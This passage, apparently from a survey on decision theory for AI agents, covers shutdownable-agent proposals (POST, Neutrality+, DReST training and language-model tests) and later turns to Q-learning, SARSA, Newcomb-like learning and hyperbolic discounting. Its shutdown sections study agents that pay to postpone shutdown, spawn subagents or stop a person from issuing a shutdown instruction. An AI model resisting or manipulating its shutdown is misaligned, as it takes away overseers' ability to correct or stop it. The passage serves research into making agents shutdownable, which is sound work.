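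POST applies to choices between certain outcomes, but an agent in the real world chooses between lotteries. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a principle called Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it for lotteries X and Y that give a positive probability to the same finite set of shutdown times. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

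Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at time l, and the sum runs over all the possible times. The probabilities of those times do not appear. The agent therefore acts as if it could not affect when it shuts down.

Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down later, when its work would score 9. Its expected score is 5.1. The agent could put effort into raising the chance of later shutdown to 75%, but this would lower the two scores to 1 and 7. The expected score would then be 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would make the effort. If utility equals score, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would not, because it compares the unweighted sums 3 + 9 = 12 and 1 + 7 = 8.

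One step in the argument from POST to neutrality is that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will not pay to shift probability from one to the other. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) compare an agent that does pay to a person who decides to settle a choice by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour, but describe the argument as somewhat speculative.

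The argument also assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better for at least one possible shutdown time and no worse for any other. If some form of resistance improved the agent's work for every possible shutdown time, neutrality would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

A choice rule like Petersen's protects an agent from money pumps, but it can also bring back the kind of behaviour that incomplete preferences were supposed to prevent. Suppose an agent can finish at noon with a score of 5 or postpone its shutdown until evening for a score of 9. After postponing, it can still cancel and finish at noon, but with a score of 4. POST gives it no preference between cancelling and continuing. But if the agent must also avoid worse versions of options it passed up, it can't cancel, because finishing at noon with 4 is worse than finishing at noon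 with 5. It therefore acts as though it preferred the longer trajectory. Participants in the debate call this *trammelling*. Neutrality would stop an agent from giving something up to postpone shutdown in the first place, but only where Neutrality's conditions hold.

### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. To satisfy POST, the agent should therefore pick a trajectory length at random and then do as well as possible for that length.

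They train agents with a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small environment many times. In run i, it collects coins, and the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the current length. Dividing by m gives perfect performance the same value at every length. The first factor lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often.

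With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor is 1 in the first run. In the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its choice and 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't observe which run it is in or what it chose before. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2. Over 32 runs with perfect coin collection, this policy earns about 32.7 on average, while always choosing the same length earns about 15.9.

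Here, unlike in an ordinary MDP, randomising beats every deterministic policy because the reward depends on a past that the agent can't see. The training signal is still a single number, and its total over all the runs gives a complete ranking of every possible series of runs. The agent lacks a preference only when we look at one run at a time.

In the first experiments, the agent moved around a grid with coins of values 1, 2 and 3. A run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. They measured *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it presses the button half the time and 0 when it always makes the same choice. They measured *usefulness* by the share of the available coins it collected, given its chosen length.

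| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means choosing one length about 97% of the time. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and collected the best coin whether or not they pressed it.

A designer may not know m in the real world, so Thornley and colleagues repeated the experiment in another grid without dividing by m. They kept the value of one coin at 1 and varied the value of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time, so these agents were far from indifferent to the size of the reward. Thornley and colleagues say that even a biased random choice would be enough for their argument.

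Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. In a revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* from October 2026, the two kinds of DReST agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the test grids, compared with 0 for agents trained on the ordinary reward. They were also 11% and 17% more useful by the measure above. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that randomness helped keep the DReST agents from relying on details of those grids.

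### Tests on language models

The revision also replaced the paper's earlier results for language models, which partly reflected the order in which the prompts listed the options. The new experiments use four open-weight models and randomise the order. Each training prompt describes a task, such as analysing data for an economist, and asks the model to choose a shutdown time and the quality of its work. On tasks of unfamiliar kinds, DReST models almost always chose the better work, and their neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88. Models trained on the ordinary reward had a neutrality of at most 0.06. (The test estimated neutrality from eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly random model would average only about 0.90.)

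A harder test measured whether the effects of this training carried over from guaranteed outcomes to lotteries. In each of 500 prompts, the model could accept lower scores at both shutdown times in exchange for a better chance of the later one, as in the earlier example with 5.1 and 5.5. A neutral agent never makes this trade. A second test used 300 prompts in which the trade raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model made the trade.

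| Model | Main test: ordinary reward | Main test: DReST | Small gains: ordinary reward | Small gains: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved every model towards neutrality, but on the main test all four still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more. If the training had only made their answers more random, the rates would have moved towards 50% and not below it. Qwen3-14B fell to 44.6% on the test with small gains, which noise alone would not explain, while Granite's 48.3% is too close to 50% to add much evidence. DReST models also still chose the better option more than 91% of the time in tests where one option was better at one or both shutdown times and no worse at the other.

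Those control tests also show a limit of neutrality. When influencing shutdown improved the work, DReST models influenced it in over 90% of answers, which neutrality permits. A reply in the discussion of the paper concedes that, for the same reason, POST alone would not stop an agent from creating subagents if doing so looked good enough for every possible shutdown time. All the language-model results come from short written scenarios, so they don't show how such a model would behave if it could affect its own shutdown during a long task.

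### Disagreement over the shutdown theorem

Thornley's theorem relies on six assumptions. Five concern the structure of preferences and planning, such as transitivity and reasoning backwards from later choices. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it manipulated the shutdown button, except for the consequences of doing so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not challenge the first five but argues that the sixth may fail once a person has asked the agent to shut down.

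He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now expect shutdown to be better. Second, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish between a history in which it obeys a request and one in which it defies the request, even if everything afterwards is the same. The first change is compatible with all six assumptions, but the second violates the sixth.

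Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that agents would need such training only if they were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. Agents can fail to do everything we want without being that indifferent to us. This reply limits what the theorem shows about catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about ordinary tasks, where a request to stop may not signal serious danger.

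Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less capable. Suppose an agent can collect coins worth 2 in a short game, or press a button and collect 6 in a longer one. An ordinary agent gets 6, while an agent that satisfies POST and picks each length half the time gets 4 on average. The difference grows without limit as the longer game's value rises, although with two equally likely lengths the agent always gets at least half of the maximum. The usefulness measure does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave a test of ordinary usefulness to future work.

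Neutrality+ can lead an agent to choose a plan with a lower expected score even when the agent has no influence over its shutdown. Suppose there is a 99% chance of shutdown at noon and a 1% chance of shutdown in the evening. One plan scores 5 at either time, and another scores 4 at noon and 7 in the evening. If utility equals score, the agent chooses the second plan because its two scores add up to 11 rather than 10, although its expected score is 4.03 and the first plan's is 5. A designer could give noon more weight by rescaling the utilities, but those weights would stay fixed when the probabilities changed.

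Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, accept the difficulty that Thornley identified and derive it from a different assumption. They assume that a person's preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of her preferences about the task. The agent's utility is then the sum of a task term and a shutdown term. The shutdown term gives being off the same fixed value whether the person has said "shut down" or "stay on", so no value produces the right behaviour in both cases.

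They solve this by making the value of shutdown depend on the instruction and giving obedience priority over any amount of task success. If obedience were worth 100 points, an agent would disobey for a task worth 101. Under lexical priority, it compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This ordering violates the continuity axiom from the section on rewards, while Thornley's proposal violates completeness, so neither fits a standard scalar reward.

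Giving obedience priority over the task may not be enough. If an agent would perfectly obey whichever instruction it received, both instructions rank equally on obedience, and the task then gives it a reason to prevent the person from saying "shut down". The designer has to rule that out too. If the agent is never quite certain that it will obey, it would give up all success at the task for the smallest increase in the probability of obedience.

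Benavoli and colleagues are mainly concerned with the incomplete preferences of the people an agent serves. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone in Abraham's position might choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences treats these reversals as mistakes. In their model, a system that models a person as irrational and is too certain of what she wants has less reason to defer to her, including when she wants to switch it off.

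## What learning algorithms settle on when they explore, forget or are predicted

Most agents in the earlier sections knew their environment and could plan before acting. A learning agent has to discover what its actions lead to, and what it discovers depends partly on how it behaves. Even with ordinary discounting and no special attitude to risk, it may miss the best plan if it sometimes acts at random, can't remember where it has been, or if others can predict what it will do.

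### Q-learning and SARSA

Q-learning and SARSA are two standard algorithms for learning Q-values from experience. Each keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and corrects one entry after each step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·(max over b of Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a) ].

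SARSA waits until the agent has picked its next action, a′, and makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the entry moves towards the new figure. SARSA is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

A learning agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value might never find out that another action is better. A common solution is to act at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning and SARSA differ because of these random actions. Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimate there, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes, even if that action was random.

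### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares the algorithms on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and ε stays at 0.1.

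The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares above the cliff. It therefore falls on more than a fifth of its trips along this route. The route along the top row takes 17 moves, but for most of it a single random move can't cause a fall.

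Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest route, follows it and keeps falling off. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Once performance settles in the textbook's experiment, SARSA earns roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning roughly −50.

Suppose both tables give a value of −11 to moving right from a certain square on the edge, because the goal would then be ten moves away. The agent moves right, and its next action happens to be a random step off the cliff. Both tables value that step at −113, for the penalty of 100 and another 13 moves from the start. Q-learning updates with the value of the best next action, −10, instead of the random step's value. Adding the −1 for the move gives −11, so its entry stays the same. SARSA uses the random step's value and gets −1 − 113 = −114, so with α = 0.1 it lowers its entry to −21.3. After enough such accidents,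 SARSA's table gives the edge a lower value than the detour.

Q-learning acts like a naive chooser because it ignores its own future exploration, picking the first step of a route as though it will carry out the rest. SARSA takes that exploration into account and picks the best action given how it will actually behave, as a sophisticated chooser would.

The analogy has limits. The agent on the edge falls by accident while exploring and never comes to prefer stepping off, so this is not dynamic inconsistency. Q-learning's table gives the right values for an agent that doesn't explore, and the trouble comes from using it to steer an agent that does. SARSA averages the outcomes it has experienced rather than foreseeing them by reasoning backwards.

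We can also describe the difference between SARSA and Q-learning as a difference in the problems they solve rather than in the type of chooser. If the agent never explored but wind replaced one move in ten with a random one, the detour would be the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. SARSA in effect solves this windy problem, while Q-learning solves the problem without wind. Within either problem, naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers would agree, as the earlier theorem about exponential discounting leads us to expect.

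If the designer gradually lowers ε to zero while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, both algorithms converge to the route along the edge. SARSA no longer learns the detour because exploration no longer makes the edge risky.

### Possibilism and actualism

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about people who can foresee their own failings. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review, while *actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because he would not in fact write it.

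Suppose the outcomes are worth 10 for accepting and writing, 6 for declining, and 0 for accepting and not writing. Q-learning's rule would value accepting at 10, while SARSA's would value it at 0 once the professor had failed to write often enough. Critics of possibilism object that following it leads him towards the worst outcome, and critics of actualism object that it lets him escape an obligation by being unreliable.

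The cliff example doesn't help settle this dispute. A possibilist cares about what the agent can do, and the professor can write his review. But an agent programmed to move at random a tenth of the time can't reliably walk along the edge, so a possibilist may also recommend the detour. The professor is more like the hyperbolic agent that reaches the gym door and goes home, because in both cases the later failure is a choice.

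### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a task in which the agent can make its own behavior more erratic. The episode ends when the agent reaches a gold coin worth 50 points, and a flask of whisky worth 5 points lies on the way. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

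The experimenters used Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network, and trained one version with the Q-learning rule and one with the SARSA rule. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and earned less than the SARSA version, which learned to walk around it. The Q-learning version valued the drunken state as if it would go straight to the gold after drinking, much like the self-modifying agent in an earlier section that doesn't foresee how a change to its program will alter its behaviour.

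This result applies to one update rule, not to everything called Q-learning. The experimenters had deliberately set Rainbow to look only one step ahead. When they let it add up the rewards of three actual steps before using an estimate, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those steps included the random moves it made after drinking.

Which action the algorithm records can matter just as much. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses a smaller version of the task, in which drinking doesn't change the exploration rate. Instead, once the agent drinks, the environment replaces its chosen action 90% of the time with a random one, biased away from the goal. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose, it treats the stumbling as part of the environment, like the wind on the cliff, and can learn to leave the whisky alone. If it records the action that actually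 occurred, it again learns what a sober agent could achieve.

### The absent-minded driver

Randomness may be part of the best plan for an agent that forgets, unlike exploration, which a designer can switch off. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the standard example. A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

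If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit, for a payoff of 1. But when he arrives at an exit, he reasons that this plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so he wants to exit. He has learned nothing unexpected, since he always knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. The new conclusion also undermines itself, because if he is someone who exits, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue.

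Randomising gives him a better plan. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The problem seems to return once he is on the road, because the plan that was best in the bar no longer looks best. Under this plan he meets the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. Suppose he now considers a new probability q of continuing at each exit for the rest of the journey. With probability 0.6 he is at the first exit and his expected payoff is 4q − 3q². With probability 0.4 he is at the second and his expected payoff is 4 − 3q. Keeping q = 2/3 gives an average of 1.6, while q = 1/3 gives 1.8.

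Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. The driver at an exit decides only what to do there and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he continues and this is the first exit, he gets an average of 2, since he will continue with probability 2/3 at the next. If it is the second, he gets 1. His expected payoff from continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If he exits, it is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

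In another reply, his decision covers both exits, but he counts trips instead of exits. The figure of three-fifths comes from counting exits, so a trip that reaches the second exit counts twice. If he counts trips, each choice of q has an expected payoff of 4q − 3q², as it did in the bar, and 2/3 is again the best choice.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) connects these replies to two theories of choice. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory judges it by what the agent should expect on learning that it performs the act, which may include how it acts elsewhere. The paper pairs causal decision theory with counting exits and evidential decision theory with counting trips. Under either pairing, the best initial plan remains acceptable once the driver is on the road.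 The paradoxical calculation mixes the two pairings, because the driver counts exits but also assumes that his new choice will apply at both exits.

Neither reply settles what the driver can change when he reaches an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that models of forgetful agents leave this open, and that different interpretations call for different analyses.

The example matters for artificial agents because designers sometimes want them to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that is not allowed to store information about the driver. They also mention copies of one program that run on many phones without communicating, and an agent that developers test in simulation without letting it know whether its surroundings are real.

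### What policy gradients do here

Policy-gradient methods treat the policy as a set of adjustable numbers and change them in whatever direction raises the expected return, instead of choosing between actions by comparing entries in a table. The driver's policy has one such number, p, the probability of continuing, and the expected return 4p − 3p² has slope 4 − 6p. At p = 1/2 the slope is 1, so a learner that starts there increases p until it reaches 2/3, where the slope is zero. This optimises the plan made in the bar, and the learner doesn't need to work out which exit it is at.

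The driver gets the same number by reasoning on the road. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result that the value of departing from the policy just once, added up over all the places where the agent might be, equals the slope of the initial objective in that direction. At p = 1/2, for example, continuing once is worth 2.5 at the first exit and 1 at the second. The driver reaches the second exit half the time, so the total is 3. Exiting once is worth nothing at the first exit and 4 at the second, for a total of 2. The difference, 1, equals the slope. So a gradient method can stop at exactly those policies that no single departure would improve.

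Such a point need not be the best policy. Suppose there are three exits worth 1, 0 and 10, and driving past them all is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 1. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he can't gain by deviating once. But continuing with probability 0.69 at each exit would earn him about 2.11 on average. If a gradient learner starts with a probability of continuing below about 5%, following the gradient leads it to always exit.

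Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used 61 problems to test methods that look only for resting points. A family of algorithms called regret matching reached these points much faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and found policies that were at least as good.

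A value-based learner behaves quite differently on the driver's problem. Suppose it treats "at an exit" as one state, averages the payoffs of whole trips after each action, and mostly takes the action with the higher average. While it mostly continues, its occasional exits average 2 and continuing averages 1, so it switches to exiting. While it mostly exits, its occasional decisions to continue take it to the second exit, where it leaves with a payoff of 4, so it switches back. It keeps alternating between the two actions, as the driver who can't randomise does.

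### Newcomb's problem for a learner

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, you face an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the million.

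In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learning algorithms that face such a problem repeatedly. They extend the MDP so that rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their practical example, other drivers treat a self-driving car as usual if it drives carefully only on a few randomly chosen days, but cut in front of it if they know that this kind of car always drives carefully.

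In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's probability of taking one box. The predictor knows p, so the average rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5.

A policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so always taking one box is best and earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. Yet for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that takes one box 90% of the time sees averages of 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it shifts towards taking both. As it shifts, both averages fall by the same amount, and taking both still looks better by 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 at every step, and the value in its table for taking one box is correctly 0.

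Bell and colleagues study learners that increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate if the policy settles down. They prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are each best given that the agent follows that policy. If the limiting policy kept using an inferior action, the learner would eventually estimate that action's value as lower and choose it less and less. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so no learner of this kind can converge to the best policy, which is to take one.

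The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the agent takes action A with probability p and action B otherwise. B earns −100(p − 1/2)² on average, and A always earns 1 more. The best policy takes A with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes A and earns −24.

The theorem requires the agent to keep exploring forever. A learner that stops trying to take both boxes too early may never discover that doing so pays more, and it can settle on taking one. Bell and colleagues prove that without endless exploration, the policy the agent converges to only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this condition.

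The theorem also depends on what the predictor can forecast. Suppose it forecasts each individual choice with 90% accuracy, whatever the agent's policy. Taking one box then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and taking both earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. This is an ordinary MDP, so a Q-learner will take one box. The algorithm takes both boxes when its occasional experiments leave the prediction unchanged, and one box when the prediction usually changes with them, so it isn't simply an implementation of causal decision theory.

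The standard policy-gradient method also goes wrong in Newcomb's problem, even though the slope of the expected reward, 5 + 5p, is positive. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, but the calculation for this example is short. The method estimates the slope from sampled actions and their rewards, and it treats the reward for each action as fixed. Since taking one box earns 5 less than taking both, the method lowers p. Its estimate leaves out +10 of the slope, which comes from both rewards rising with p and can't be seen in any single sample. In the driver's problem the estimate is complete, because the trips he samples include his behaviour at both exits. A learner that estimated the value of whole policies, by trying each one for long enough for the predictor to adapt, would find the right direction in Newcomb's problem as well.

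### Learners that never settle

Under mild conditions a ratifiable policy exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who has predicted your policy, waits in the city where he expects you to be. You get 10 if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to pick each city with equal probability. A learner that takes whichever action looks better, except for rare experiments, can't do this, so it never converges.

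*Softmax* learners make the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/temperature) and slowly lower the temperature, so they can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected return is 20a − 15a², which is five times the absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p², so the best probability is again 2/3. The learners usually found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

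Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the actions. A softmax learner near that mixture drifts away from it, and they prove that the learner almost surely never converges. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In their experiments on that game, learners that mostly took the best-looking action went through longer and longer cycles.

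### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Should an agent want the ratifiable policy or the one with the higher return? Some writers think that rational agents choose policies, including Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published functional decision theory in 2017.

Their favourite example comes from Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert, and a passing driver who is very good at reading people offers to take you to town if you pay him $1,000 when you get there. You have no money with you, and nobody could make you pay later. Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend keeping the money. The driver foresees that you won't pay, so he leaves you in the desert.

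| Policy | What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | Takes you | $999,000 |
| Keep the money | Leaves you | 0 |

An updateless agent compares these policies using its initial beliefs and follows the best one, even once the agent knows it is safe. A functional decision theorist treats its decision as the result of a calculation that the driver has, in effect, already carried out in the desert. It chooses the result that would lead to the best outcome, so it pays. Both theories also recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent can easily solve the absent-minded driver problem by maximising 4p − 3p², without needing a view about which exit it has reached. Wei Dai discussed that problem in a 2009 post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*.

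An updateless agent resembles a resolute chooser, but a resolute chooser keeps to a plan it once made. The updateless agent follows the plan it *would* have made, so it pays the driver even if it had never thought about deserts before it was stranded in one. The hitchhiker's situation differs from the toxin puzzle because the driver wants the money, whereas the toxin puzzle rewards an intention.

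The most familiar objection is that paying in town is a loss. A disposition to pay may be worth having, but, as with Parfit's example of the robber and the drug, it doesn't follow that acting on it is rational. The objection seems stronger where the agent never benefits. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent that sees tails pays the $100, although it knows it will get nothing back. Like Machina's agent, it bases its choice on a branch that can no longer happen.

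Wolfgang Schwarz develops a more general objection in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a 2021 essay on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Ahmed describes a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box. After choosing, but before looking, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. The four plans pay, in dollars:

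| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet it was right | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet it was wrong | 175 | −25 |

At the betting stage, the agent should bet that the predictor was right, since it nearly always is. A causal decision theorist who foresees that bet may take one box and expect $125. But whatever the predictor predicted, taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong would have paid $50 more. So causal decision theory permits a series of acts that it would reject as a complete plan, although the agent's preferences never change. Ahmed counts this against the theory.

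Schwarz replies that an agent never chooses a complete plan. When you pick a box, your later bet is as far outside your control as another person's act, and two people can each act well and still miss an outcome they would both prefer. If Schwarz is right, we can't criticize the hitchhiker in town on the grounds that a different policy would have saved him, because he can't choose a policy there. An updateless agent also ends up with $125 in Ahmed's problem, but because it compares the plans by their payoffs under a reliable predictor, which are $125, $75, $25 and −$25.

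Other objections concern whether the theories are complete. Applying functional decision theory requires saying what would follow if a calculation had a different result, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. We also need to know when two different programs count as carrying out the same calculation. Updateless decision theory needs a set of initial beliefs, and it isn't obvious which of an agent's past beliefs should count as initial. When there are several updateless agents, each chooses a policy without controlling the others' policies, so the usual problems of game theory arise again at the planning stage.

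Schwarz's point has less force for someone who designs agents. A designer does choose a policy before any predictor examines the agent, and so has a reason to build an agent that pays in town. Whether that agent acts rationally when it pays is still in dispute.

### Convergence theorems and large trained systems

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and SARSA assume that the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair, tries every pair infinitely often and lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule. A large neural network meets none of these conditions exactly. It uses the same parameters for all situations, so correcting one estimate changes others, and it trains for a limited time. Bell and colleagues' theorem is more general, because it requires only that the estimates become accurate if the policy settles. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular network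 meets this requirement.

Learning can be slow or unstable even on tiny problems. Bell and colleagues found that convergence often took a long time in problems with a single state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* needed carefully tuned settings to get agents to maximise reward on small grids, and it left out the worst quarter of the runs for each algorithm. A theorem about what an algorithm converges to in the limit does not show how close a system is to that limit when its developers stop training.

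Developers may also freeze a system before they release it. A frozen system no longer corrects its estimates, so if people then learn to predict it, training won't push it towards or away from a ratifiable policy. Whether it would take both boxes depends on how it generalises from the situations in its training. If none of those involved a predictor, policies that would take one box and policies that would take both could have earned the same reward.

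## Computer experiments with non-exponential discounting and risk

The learners in the previous section used exponential discounting or faced problems too short for discounting to matter. Non-exponential discounting makes learning harder because the usual Bellman equation no longer holds. Researchers have developed several methods to deal with this, but the methods lead to different policies, and comparing their scores can hide the difference.

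### Averaging many exponential discounters

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, brought hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning, which estimates values with neural networks. Their method uses the identity

1/(1 + kt) = (1/k) ∫ γ^(t + 1/k − 1) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of γᵗ over all discount factors, where γ has weight (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). When k is 1, all factors have equal weight, and the averages for t = 0, 1 and 2 are the gym agent's weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A smaller k gives more weight to factors near 1.

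Since a return is a sum of weighted rewards, the hyperbolic value of an action under any fixed policy is the same weighted average of its exponential values, and ordinary methods can learn each of those. No agent can learn infinitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a few discount factors. In their experiments on video games, one network processes the screen and passes the result to ten small output layers, called heads. Each head estimates Q-values for one discount factor.

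The averaging is exact only if all the heads evaluate the same policy. Under the standard Q-learning rule, each head instead evaluates the continuation that is best under its own discount factor. In the gym example, heads with γ above 8/15 value buying as if the agent will then exercise, and the rest as if it will go home. The average value of buying across all heads is about 1.76, although the best single plan is worth only 1. The agent therefore buys and then goes home, like a naive chooser. If every head evaluated what the agent does at the door, the agent would go straight home, like a sophisticated chooser.

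### Unknown risks and Atari games

Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic weights with Peter Sozou's 1998 argument. Suppose an agent faces a constant risk of death but doesn't know how large it is. If its beliefs about the risk λ have density (1/k)·exp(−λ/k), its chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt). To collect as much reward as possible before it dies, the agent should initially weight rewards by this hyperbolic function.

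"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" tests hyperbolic discounting in Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. Each test episode has a new, hidden risk of death. With a discount parameter of k = 0.05, path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²), so paths 4 and 5 tie for best at about 2.22. The hyperbolic agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while every exponential agent had an error of at least 0.566. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 still picks one of the best paths, but it ranks some others incorrectly. For example, it values path 1 at 0.98 and path 10 at 0.80, when their true values are 0.95 and 1.67.

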